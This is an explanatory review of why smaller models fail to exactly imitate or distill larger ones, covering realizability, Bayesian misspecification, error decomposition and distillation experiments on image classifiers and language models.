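# Capacity gaps when smaller models imitate, distill or predict larger ones

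## What it means for a learner to be able to model another agent

A learner is any system, such as a neural network in training or a player in a repeated game, that builds a model from its observations and uses it to predict what comes next. Many learners share their world with other agents, whose actions are part of what they have to predict. If some of those agents are at least as complex as the learner, can any model the learner can hold be exactly right?

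Game theorists have worked on a version of this question since the early 1990s. Machine-learning engineers encountered a similar one through distillation, in which they train one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually much larger. The ordinary purpose is to get a model that behaves like the teacher but takes less compute to run. Students rarely match their teachers exactly, and beyond some point a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. This finding is called the capacity gap, where capacity means what a learner can represent and also find by training, given its size, data and compute. Whether such gaps are relevant to the game theorists' question depends on why they arise.

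### Realizability and the grain of truth

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of models it could end up with. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, the class is every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights. Realizability means that the class contains the process that generates the learner's observations.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example. A learner watches coin flips and considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. It starts with even odds and updates by Bayes' rule, which shifts belief toward whichever hypothesis gave the observed flip a higher probability. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the hypothesis class contains the truth and the learner soon settles on it.

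If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally wrong, but the learner does not stay undecided. Each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four, so 55 heads in 100 flips leaves odds of about a million to one. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven in more than a third of 100-flip runs. The learner becomes nearly certain of one false hypothesis, and a few hundred flips later it may be just as certain of the other. Adding every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to the hypotheses fixes the problem here, though Grünwald and van Ommen warn that filling in the gaps between hypotheses is not enough in larger problems.

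Game theorists call the same condition a grain of truth. A player's prior meets it by giving positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if players in an infinitely repeated game have such priors and respond optimally to their beliefs, they come to predict each other accurately and to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by being the only one to change strategy.

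The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is better off defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Consider the class of strategies "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, then defect forever", with one strategy for each t and one that never defects first. The best response to any prior over this class is itself in the class, so two Bayesian players each have a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside it. Expanding the set of opponents the learner can represent has made the learner itself an opponent that an identical learner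 cannot represent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same circularity for agents in general; several impossibility theorems limit how it can be resolved, and an idealized device called a reflective oracle provides one solution.

### How wrong is a wrong model?

A model outside the truth may still be close to it, so the question needs a measure of distance. Language models make a convenient illustration. They predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, by giving a probability to every possible next token. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the teacher and the student give them these probabilities:

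| Token | Teacher | Student | Student's surprise, in nats | Contribution to KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.693 | +0.109 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.609 | +0.122 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.204 | −0.110 |

A model's surprise at a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The cross-entropy is the student's average surprise over tokens the teacher produces, here 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 1.204, or about 1.02 nats per token. The teacher's average surprise at its own tokens is its entropy, about 0.90 nats. The difference, about 0.12 nats, is the KL divergence from teacher to student, which measures the extra surprise from predicting the teacher's tokens with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language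 Models* (2026) states more generally that a language model's expected loss, the cross-entropy, equals entropy plus KL divergence, and that only the KL part is reducible.

The split matters because entropy is easy to mistake for a gap. Even a perfect copy of this teacher has a cross-entropy of 0.90 nats. The copy matches the teacher's sampled token 60% of the time if it always predicts the most likely token, and 46% of the time if it samples its own. No other model could beat 60% from the same context, since the misses come from the teacher's randomness rather than from errors in the copy.

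The imperfect student also guesses right 60% of the time, because it ranks A first just as the teacher does, so guessing accuracy doesn't reveal its error. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures fidelity, the closeness of a student's outputs to its teacher's, by how often their top choices agree and by the average KL divergence. The student in the table would have a perfect score on the first measure but a visible error on the second.

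### Agents inside the world they model

The best-known argument that a learner must go without realizability comes from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*. They contrast real agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is bigger than anything it models, and it stands outside its environment as a player stands outside a video game. A real agent is part of its environment and therefore smaller than it, so they argue that it has no room for an accurate and fully detailed model of the whole. Such a model would also have to include the agent and everything in it, including the model itself. *Embedded World-Models*, the web version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Bayesian learning starts with a set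 of complete hypotheses and discards the ones that fail, so an agent that cannot store even one correct hypothesis cannot start that way.

A learner can sometimes store a full description of itself or of a much larger world. A short program can print its own complete source code, and a few simple rules can generate an enormous world. Demski and Garrabrant largely grant this, writing that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. But a Bayesian learner has to know what probability each hypothesis gives to the next observation in order to judge the hypothesis, so a correct theory is no use if its predictions arrive after the events. A learner smaller than its world therefore seems unable to have a model of it that runs in time and in full detail, unless the world is regular enough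 to compute faster than it unfolds. For predicting another agent, this limit on running a model matters more than any limit on storing one.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, make the strong claim that realizability works only when the learner is more expressive than its environment, and that it fails once the environment contains agents of similar or greater power. In their example, Alice and Bob play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H, in which case at least one of them faces an opponent outside the class.

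Equal size does not produce this result on its own, however. Physicists who study learning with the tools of statistical mechanics have long trained student networks on examples from teacher networks, and *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* sets out the convention: if the teacher has the student's own architecture, the rule is realizable, since the student could develop the same weights. The study makes the rule unrealizable by giving the teacher more units. So a frozen peer, an agent of the learner's own size that has stopped changing, can sit comfortably inside the learner's class. It is when the peer keeps learning that the picture changes, because a network in training is a succession of functions, and which one comes next may depend on what the learner does. The learner also has the rest of the world to model with the same resources. (The big world hypothesis, which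 *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) recasts for agents inside their environments, makes the general claim that the world exceeds any agent's capacity.)

### What goes and what stays without realizability

Demski and Garrabrant list five things that a Bayesian learner can lose when the truth is outside its class:

- its beliefs may oscillate forever instead of settling;
- its probabilities may be uncalibrated, so that events it calls 90% likely do not happen 90% of the time;
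- its estimates of simple statistics such as a mean may be arbitrarily bad;
- its estimates of hidden variables may be bad;
- it may fail to identify what causes what.

Statisticians call most of these misspecification. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), beliefs in well-behaved cases settle on the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. But the learner's stated uncertainty no longer matches its real error rate, and more data generally does not help. When several members are equally close, belief can alternate among them without end, as it can with the fair coin. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recounts this 1966 result of Robert Berk's.

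A regression experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen illustrates the third item on the list. About half of their data points lay exactly on the true line and the rest were scattered around it, but every model in the class assumed equal scatter everywhere. Although the simplest model had the correct line, the Bayesian learner shifted its belief to increasingly complicated models, and up to about 100 data points its average squared error was roughly three times that of the simplest model. The fourth item is probably the most troublesome for a learner that models another agent, because the agent's goals and beliefs are hidden variables. The learner could predict the agent's actions tolerably well while being wrong about those goals and beliefs.

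One guarantee still holds even if none of the learner's hypotheses is true. If the learner's prior gives hypothesis h the probability π(h), its combined prediction gives any sequence of observations at least π(h) times the probability that h gives it. The learner's total surprise, measured as negative log probability, therefore exceeds that of h by at most −ln π(h), however long the sequence is. This limit is 0.69 nats for two equally weighted hypotheses and 13.8 nats for a million.

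The guarantee is only relative to the best hypothesis in the class, which may itself predict badly. If the coin is fair, either of the two hypotheses above has a log loss about 0.22 nats per flip higher than the truth. Over 1,000 flips, the learner stays within 0.69 nats of the better hypothesis, but both fall roughly 200 nats behind the truth. The bound also covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. Learning theorists also use broader, agnostic guarantees, which ensure performance close to the best in a given class whatever the environment does. But Kosoy and Pathak note that these are hard to obtain outside supervised learning, and that they usually require a prohibitive amount of data for learners that act and see the results.

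### Three sources of mismatch

A poor fit between a model and its source does not prove that the source was out of reach. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a learner's excess error into three parts, and the division is still standard in reviews such as Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

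A fair coin can illustrate each of them. If the model class contains only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, the best available model has an approximation error of 0.22 nats per flip, which no amount of data or training will reduce. If the class instead covers the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, but the learner has seen only ten flips, seven of them heads, it settles on 0.7. This gives an estimation error of 0.09 nats per flip, which more flips would remove. If the learner has the wide class and 10,000 flips, almost exactly half of them heads, but its training procedure starts at 0.8 and stops early at 0.6, the remaining 0.02 nats per flip are optimization error, which better training would remove.

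Of the three errors, only approximation error reflects non-realizability. The errors also trade off against one another. A larger class lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error, and a learner with limited computing time may do best to accept some optimization error. In a real network, the total error usually combines all three, and how much each contributes can't be determined from the total alone.

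In distillation, a large total error does not prove that the student lacks capacity. Stanton and colleagues gave some students the same architecture as their teachers, so approximation error was zero, since the teacher's own weights would have made a perfect student. On harder tasks, a large mismatch still remained. The researchers tested data and training separately and identified difficulties in optimization as a key reason. A smaller student may fail for the same reason, because it may be able to represent the teacher's function but not learn it in training.

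### Why distillation is a useful test

A learner often cannot tell from observations alone whether its class of functions contains the true one. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves this using a class with a single function, which always predicts ½. The class is right if every label is a fair coin toss, but badly wrong if a fixed rule gives each input a label of 0 or 1. When there are so many possible inputs that none is likely to come up twice, the learner cannot tell these two cases apart.

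Human text poses a similar difficulty. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a model's loss on a given word does not show how much comes from the writer's free choice and how much from the model's error, short of asking people. This difficulty disappears when the source is a neural network, because an experimenter can read the teacher's full probabilities in any context and compute the KL divergence there directly. The experimenter can also reduce estimation error by making as many queries as the budget allows, and can choose both designs to make the problem realizable for comparison. Because the teacher is normally frozen and does not adapt to the student, distillation is also easier than modeling a peer that learns.

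The student approximates the teacher, which itself approximates the true rule behind the task, so the experiments must specify which of the two the student is supposed to match. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) reviews older work on simple networks in which a student came closer to the true rule than its imperfect teacher did. Such a student is a success if judged on accuracy but a failure if judged on fidelity, since a perfect copy would have repeated the teacher's mistakes.

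## Image classifiers that fail to copy larger ones

Much of the early evidence for the capacity gap comes from image classifiers, which give each picture a probability for every label on a fixed list.

### Distillation with softened targets

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. For each image the teacher computes a score for every class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

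p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a cat and produces these scores:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 0.982 | 0.665 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.018 | 0.245 |
| Truck | −2 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

At a temperature of 1, the teacher's output for a photo of a cat contains little more than the label "cat". At a temperature of 4, a student can also learn that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. Hinton and colleagues argue that the relative probabilities of wrong answers such as "dog" and "truck" show how the teacher generalizes, which the labels alone do not.

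The student computes its own probabilities at the same raised temperature, and training adjusts its weights to bring them closer to the teacher's. Where the true labels are available, the student's loss usually has a second term:

student loss = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy with the true label at temperature 1 + λ × T² × cross-entropy with the teacher's softened probabilities at temperature T

The weight λ sets the balance between the two loss terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight on the teacher. The softened term's gradients shrink in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

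The temperature also determines how much of the teacher's output the student has to match. When it is very high, the gradient on each logit becomes proportional to the difference between the student's logit and the teacher's, so the student has to reproduce even the scores of very implausible classes. At lower temperatures, those scores have little effect on training.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, without any of the large network's safeguards against overfitting. The same small network made 74 errors when it also had to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The small network was therefore big enough to come within seven errors of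 the large one, and most of its original shortfall came from how it was trained.

In every experiment below, if a student of fixed size does better under a different training procedure, its size did not cause the part of the shortfall that disappeared. A student's failure to improve does not show that its size is the cause, because a procedure that hasn't been tried might still help.

The student's size seemed to affect which temperature worked best. When Hinton and colleagues cut the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones. They took this as a sign that a student much too small to learn everything from the teacher does better when it ignores the very negative logits.

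### A better teacher and a worse student

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. Their main experiments used wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes. The name WRN16-8 means a wide residual network with 16 layers and eight times the basic width. The student here is always WRN16-1, which has 0.17 million parameters, and its errors are averages over five runs.

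| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher error | Student error | Test images on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | – | – | 8.75% | – |
| WRN16-1 | 0.17 | 8.75% | 8.18% | – |
| WRN16-2 | 0.69 | 6.27% | 7.61% | – |
| WRN16-3 | 1.55 | 5.34% | 7.68% | 6.32% |
| WRN16-4 | 2.74 | 4.96% | 7.73% | 6.52% |
| WRN16-6 | 6.17 | 4.53% | 7.93% | 6.91% |
| WRN16-8 | 10.96 | 4.41% | 8.03% | 7.01% |

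Beyond WRN16-2, each increase in teacher size made the teacher more accurate and the student less accurate. The drops in student accuracy were consistent but small, often smaller than the variation between runs. Even the largest teacher's student did better than a student with no teacher, so on CIFAR-10 the capacity gap reduced the benefit of distillation without eliminating it.

On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, distilling throughout training made a ResNet18 student worse (ResNets are residual networks numbered by depth). The student's error was 30.24% when it learned from labels alone, and 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95% with ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50 as teachers. Switching off the distillation term partway through and finishing on labels brought all three errors below 30.24%, but larger teachers still produced worse students.

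Cho and Hariharan considered two explanations: the student might copy a large teacher well but gain nothing from it, or it might be unable to copy the teacher. They chose the second because disagreement between student and teacher rose with teacher size. They concluded that the small student cannot represent the large teacher's solution, which is approximation error in the terms of the previous section.

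Their numbers support this only weakly. On the training images, the student disagreed with WRN16-3 on 1.70% and with WRN16-8 on 1.69%, so the extra mismatch appeared only on images it had not trained on. A student that could not represent the larger teacher's function should have matched it less well on the training images too, although comparing only top choices would miss differences in the probabilities. Part of the rise on test images also follows from the difference in error rates between student and teacher. Two classifiers must disagree on at least that share of images, and this minimum rose from 2.3% with WRN16-3 to 3.6% with WRN16-8. On ImageNet, the distillation loss under the standard procedure was highest for the smallest teacher. It rose steadily with teacher size only in the runs that switched distillation off early.

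Stopping the teacher's training early, after 65 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 200, raised the error of WRN16-8 from 4.41% to 5.27%. But its student's error fell from 8.03% to 7.48%, which was lower than with any fully trained teacher. The early-stopped teacher still had 10.96 million parameters, 64 times as many as the student, so a teacher's parameter count does not by itself make it hard to learn from. The difficulty depends on the function the teacher computes, and the last part of training seems to make that function less suitable for a small student.

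### Stepping stones between teacher and student

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, found the same rise and fall with plain convolutional networks. A student with two convolutional layers first improved and then got worse as its teacher grew from four layers to ten. They suggested that a larger teacher provides better supervision, but that its function is harder for the student to match and its more confident predictions make the targets less soft.

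"Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant" proposed training a mid-sized network, the teacher assistant, to copy the teacher, and then training the student to copy the assistant. On CIFAR-100, a two-layer student reached 41.09% accuracy when trained on labels alone, 44.57% when it copied a ten-layer teacher directly, and 44.92% when it copied a four-layer assistant. On ImageNet, a ResNet14 student reached 66.60% when it copied a ResNet50 teacher directly and 67.36% with a ResNet20 assistant in between.

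Cho and Hariharan had tried the same idea and found almost no benefit. Distilling WRN16-8 into WRN16-3 and then into WRN16-1 gave an error of 7.99%, against 8.03% for direct distillation. This may conflict less with the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues than it seems to. In three of their five comparisons, the assistant added less than half a percentage point. They also reported the best test accuracy from 120 trials with different settings, which tends to inflate results and makes small differences hard to trust.

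The two groups' results on stopping the teacher early also seem to conflict, but they are compatible. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a six-layer teacher for 5, 10, 15 or 100 epochs and found that the more accurate teacher always produced the better student. Cho and Hariharan found that stopping at 35 epochs was too early and that 65 was best for most teachers of the smallest student. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested nothing between 15 and 100 epochs, so they could have missed a benefit from stopping near 65.

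The strongest evidence from this line of work comes from a follow-up, *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020). Son, Na and colleagues argued that errors accumulate along a chain of assistants because each network learns only from the one before it, so they trained every network in the chain on the outputs of all the larger ones at once. On CIFAR-100, the two-layer student then reached 48.92% accuracy, compared with 45.14% at the end of an ordinary chain. The four-layer assistant reached 57.63%, higher than the ten-layer teacher's 56.15%.

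These students had the same number of layers as before, so at least four points of the two-layer student's shortfall under direct distillation came from the way it was taught. Mirzadeh and colleagues had explained the benefit of assistants with a theoretical argument that splits the error into approximation and estimation parts. The argument compares upper bounds, not actual errors, and lacks a separate term for optimization, which the later result suggests it needs.

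### Teacher confidence

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Disitllation*, looked for a specific feature of large teachers that small students fail to match. They trained a ResNet14 student on CIFAR-100 with progressively larger teachers. The student's mismatch with its teacher kept rising as the teachers grew, and its accuracy fell once the teacher was larger than a ResNet32. The difference in confidence, the probability each network gives its top choice, also grew.

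Their explanation starts with how classifiers train. Once a network gets nearly every training image right, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more certain, and a large network can become more certain than a small one. A teacher's probabilities therefore reflect both which classes resemble each other and how certain the teacher is, which depends partly on its size.

An image's logits form a vector whose length largely determines confidence and whose direction contains the relations between classes. Guo and colleagues separated the length from the direction. In four of five teacher-student pairings, students trained on the labels and the teacher's vector length did slightly worse than students with no teacher. The researchers then rescaled the student's and teacher's vectors to a common length, so the student had to match only the direction. This improved on ordinary distillation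 in all five pairings, by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

The effect was larger on ImageNet. With ordinary distillation from a ResNet50 teacher, a ResNet18 student reached 69.1% accuracy, below the 69.9% it reached when trained on labels alone. With rescaled logits and slightly longer training, it reached 73.0%. The larger ResNet152 teacher gave 72.7%, so a small capacity gap remained.

Cho and Hariharan had already ruled out overconfident teachers as the cause, because raising the temperature to 20 did not help. But the temperature divides both networks' logits by the same number, which leaves the ratio of the logits' lengths unchanged, so this test could not have removed the mismatch in length that Guo and colleagues describe.

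Multiplying any network's final scores by a constant can raise its confidence on every image, so a small network can be as confident as a large one. It is presumably harder to be very confident on only the right images, and a small network may lack the capacity for that. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by not training the student to match the teacher's confidence on each image. Their students are more accurate, but that confidence is part of the behavior that anyone predicting the teacher would need to predict.

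### The same architecture and still no copy

Stanton and colleagues tested students that had the same architecture as their teachers, starting with an easy task. They trained LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, on 200 MNIST digits and distilled it into a second LeNet-5 using a much larger set of images. When that set was large enough, the student made the same prediction as the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

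On CIFAR-100, the student and teacher again had the same architecture, ResNet-56. They agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even when the distillation data included 50,000 additional synthetic images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student agreed with its ResNet-50 teacher on 85.5% of test images.

Even these figures overstate how well the students copy their teachers, because two good classifiers agree on many images simply by both being right. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher. This second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the student trained to copy that teacher did.

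They went through the possible causes one at a time:

- **Size.** Moving from a ResNet-20 to a ResNet-56 student, with the teachers unchanged, added only two or three points of agreement. Going from ResNet-56 to ResNet-110 improved accuracy but not agreement.
- **Data.** With a teacher made of five networks whose predictions are averaged, the best of many ways of varying the training images gave 86% agreement, against 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops. Images that the teacher had never trained on did no better.
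- **Training.** The students often failed to match the teacher even on the distillation data. In a simplified test with ResNet-20 networks, agreement on those data was 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. A different optimizer, Adam, made it worse.

In one test, the student started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, the trained student still disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Gradient descent could reach the teacher's solution, but only when it started nearby. Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference.

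This result is a very clear demonstration of optimization error, but it does not show that size never matters. When a student is smaller than its teacher, no perfect solution is known in advance, so researchers cannot start training near one and test whether training stays there.

Stanton and colleagues also found that larger teachers can be easier to copy. When they replaced the single ImageNet teacher with an average of five ResNet-50s, agreement between student and teacher rose from 85.5% to 88.4%. They suggest that averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. Because the averaged teacher has five times as many parameters, this is further evidence that the difficulty of copying a teacher depends more on the shape of its function than on its size.

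### Very long training

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, took the difficulty of training as their starting point. They treated distillation as matching two functions, which led them to three choices. Teacher and student always see exactly the same crop of each image, a technique called mixup blends pairs of images to create new inputs, and training goes on far longer than usual. Their teacher was a ResNet-152 of double width that needs about ten times the computation of the student, a ResNet-50. The teacher's accuracy on ImageNet was 83.0%. The students reached the following accuracies:

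| Student and method | 300 epochs | 1,200 epochs | 4,800 epochs | 9,600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels only | 78.08% | 78.15% | 76.59% | – |
| ResNet-50, teacher outputs computed once per image | 77.76% | 78.11% | 77.56% | 76.95% |
| ResNet-50, same crop for both | 80.08% | 81.15% | 81.58% | 81.76% |
| ResNet-50, same crop and mixup | 80.30% | 81.54% | 82.18% | 82.31% |
| MobileNet v3, same crop and mixup | 74.60% | 76.31% | 76.84% | 76.97% |

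The best distilled ResNet-50 closed about 86% of the accuracy gap between a ResNet-50 trained on labels and the teacher. Long training helped only when the teacher and student received the same inputs. When the researchers computed the teacher's outputs once and reused them, the student began to overfit. On Flowers102, which has 1,020 training images, the student's accuracy rose from 77.5% after 1,000 epochs to 96.9% after a million, close to the teacher's 97.8%. On three other datasets, the student matched or beat its teacher.

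Much of the ResNet-50's apparent limit at ordinary training lengths therefore came from unfinished optimization. The bottom row of the table is the best sign here that size also matters. MobileNet v3, a network designed for phones, had the same teacher and method but levelled off about six points below the teacher, gaining only 0.13 points from the last 4,800 epochs. Approximation error should produce a plateau like this, but the plateau isn't proof, since the students trained by Stanton and colleagues also levelled off far from a solution they could represent.

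Beyer and colleagues measured accuracy and did not report how often student and teacher agreed. The difference is important, because on ImageNet the student of Stanton and colleagues had an accuracy of 75.3% and its teacher 74.8%, yet they disagreed on 14.5% of the images. Stanton and colleagues had tried much the same ingredients, including identical inputs, mixup and longer training, and found that they improved accuracy but left a large mismatch. So a patient teacher can produce a student that is as good as itself, but whether it produces a copy is still open. (For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports an apparent conflict with the benefit of patience.)

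### Vision studies since 2025

Recent papers have not settled on one explanation. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* cites Cho and Hariharan as support for a regime in which the student's capacity is the limit. *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the gap as a compatibility problem, in which a large teacher may encode relations between classes that are beyond both what the student can represent and what it can learn by training. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much each of these two limits contributes.

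In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) examined how the amount of data, and so estimation error, affects distillation. They compared students with identical architectures that learned either from labels or from a teacher trained on the full dataset. With all of CIFAR-100, distillation added 2.1 points of accuracy. With a tenth of the images, it added 25.5 points to the 35.4% accuracy achieved with labels. Softening the labels without a teacher added only 0.4 points, so the benefit came from information in the teacher's probabilities. A student with few examples can therefore fall far short of its potential for reasons unrelated to its size.

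Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, measured fidelity directly in four pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10. Agreement between student and teacher was about the same in every pair, without the rise in disagreement that Cho and Hariharan had found. The students may have been too large to show it, since even a ResNet18 has more than 60 times the parameters of a WRN16-1. Distillation gave a statistically significant gain only for the larger student, ResNet34, of about 0.2 points. An earlier version of the paper had reported larger gains, which Yaşar now attributes to choosing the best models by their test results. The older studies report many effects of a similar size, and at least one selected its results in the same way.

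Yaşar also compared two kinds of distillation. Some students matched the teacher's outputs, as in Hinton and colleagues' method, while others matched its internal activations and never saw its logits. The students trained on activations ended up closer to the teacher's output probabilities at a temperature of 1. The comparison is not quite even, because distillation on outputs normally uses a higher temperature. But the students in each pair had the same architecture, so the ones trained on outputs had the capacity to match the teacher's outputs more closely than they did.

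## Language models distilled from larger ones

Language models allow a cleaner test of copying than image classifiers do, because they can train on fresh text instead of seeing the same images repeatedly. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple ran what they believed to be the largest controlled study of distillation so far. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In the main experiments, students learned only from their teachers' probabilities, at a temperature of 1, and not from the actual next token.

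### A formula for the student's loss

From nearly 700 distillation runs, the researchers fitted a formula for the student's cross-entropy on real text:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

- L_S and L_T are the student's and the teacher's cross-entropy on real text, so a better teacher has a lower L_T.
- N_S is the student's number of parameters and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. The last bracket shrinks as either grows.
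- L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach on D_S tokens of ordinary text with no teacher. It comes from a separate formula, 1.220 + (3355 / N_S^0.408 + 18,186 / D_S^0.431)^0.452.
- L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, which makes the teacher harder to match.
- The square bracket, with its exponent, compares the teacher with the student. It is close to 0 when the teacher is much the weaker learner of the two, and it approaches 1 as the teacher pulls ahead.

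The fitted values are c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315, f₁ = 0.090, A = 2243, α = 0.321, B = 24,181, β = 0.637 and γ = 0.764.

Take a student with 198 million parameters that trains on 128 billion tokens. Without a teacher it would reach a loss of 2.48 nats per token. The last bracket is (4.871 + 0.002)^0.764, or 3.35. Nearly all of this comes from the student's size, so more data would hardly reduce it. If the teacher's loss is 2.2, the other two factors are 0.134 and 0.561. The product of all three is 0.25, which puts the student's loss at 2.45. The same calculation for other teachers gives:

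| Teacher's loss | L_T^(−c₀) | Square bracket | Added to the teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.01 | 2.61 |
| 2.4 | 0.107 | 0.222 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 0.134 | 0.561 | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.171 | 0.818 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| 1.9 | 0.195 | 0.892 | 0.58 | 2.48 |

As the teacher improves from 2.2 to 2.0, the first term of the formula falls by 0.20 but the added term rises by 0.22, so the student gets slightly worse, which is the capacity gap. The effect is small here, about the size of the formula's typical error of up to 1%, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw the reversal directly in their runs, which is better evidence for it.

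The researchers designed the formula to include a capacity gap and to have an infinitely capable student match any teacher. As N_S and D_S grow without limit, the last bracket goes to zero and L_S approaches L_T. The formula has no constant term for a mismatch that persists at every size, so fitting it could not have revealed one. The good fit therefore doesn't show that a large enough student can copy any teacher.

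### Better teachers are harder to copy

When the goal is to predict the teacher itself, the relevant measure is the KL divergence from teacher to student, which can change quite differently from the loss on real text. Busbridge and colleagues measured it for students of three sizes and a series of increasingly large and accurate teachers. In every case, the KL divergence rose as the teacher improved, while the student's loss on real text fell and then rose.

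A student can predict the data better than its teacher does and still be an imperfect copy of the teacher. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the teacher predicts 60% and the student predicts 65%. The student's loss is 0.55 nats per flip, lower than the teacher's 0.59, but its KL divergence from the teacher is 0.005 nats, where a perfect copy's would be zero.

Some of the language models did beat their teachers in this way. When a student was larger than its teacher, it could reach a lower loss on real text, but only for a limited amount of training. With enough tokens, its loss rose again toward the teacher's. The researchers explain that a larger student can represent the teacher's function, so it eventually copies what the teacher does everywhere, including the teacher's mistakes. (The formula cannot describe these students, because everything it adds to the teacher's loss is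 positive.)

Busbridge and colleagues compared the confidence of 198-million-parameter students with that of their teachers to find where the students went wrong. The students were well calibrated against real text, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right. But they were less confident than their teachers where the teachers were most confident, and this gap grew with larger teachers. Apparently, a good teacher can identify the one likely continuation in contexts where a small student still gives weight to several. Raising the training data from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion moved the students' confidence closer to the teacher's at every teacher size, so part of the mismatch came from too little training.

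Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, explain why such students should be underconfident. They prove that if a student has finished training on the usual distillation loss, then, averaged over the training contexts,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL divergence from teacher to student

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The proof requires a softmax output layer, which standard language models have, and training to a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. At such a point, scaling all of the student's logits up or down cannot improve the loss. The identity follows from this, so whatever the student fails to copy from the teacher makes it more uncertain about the next token.

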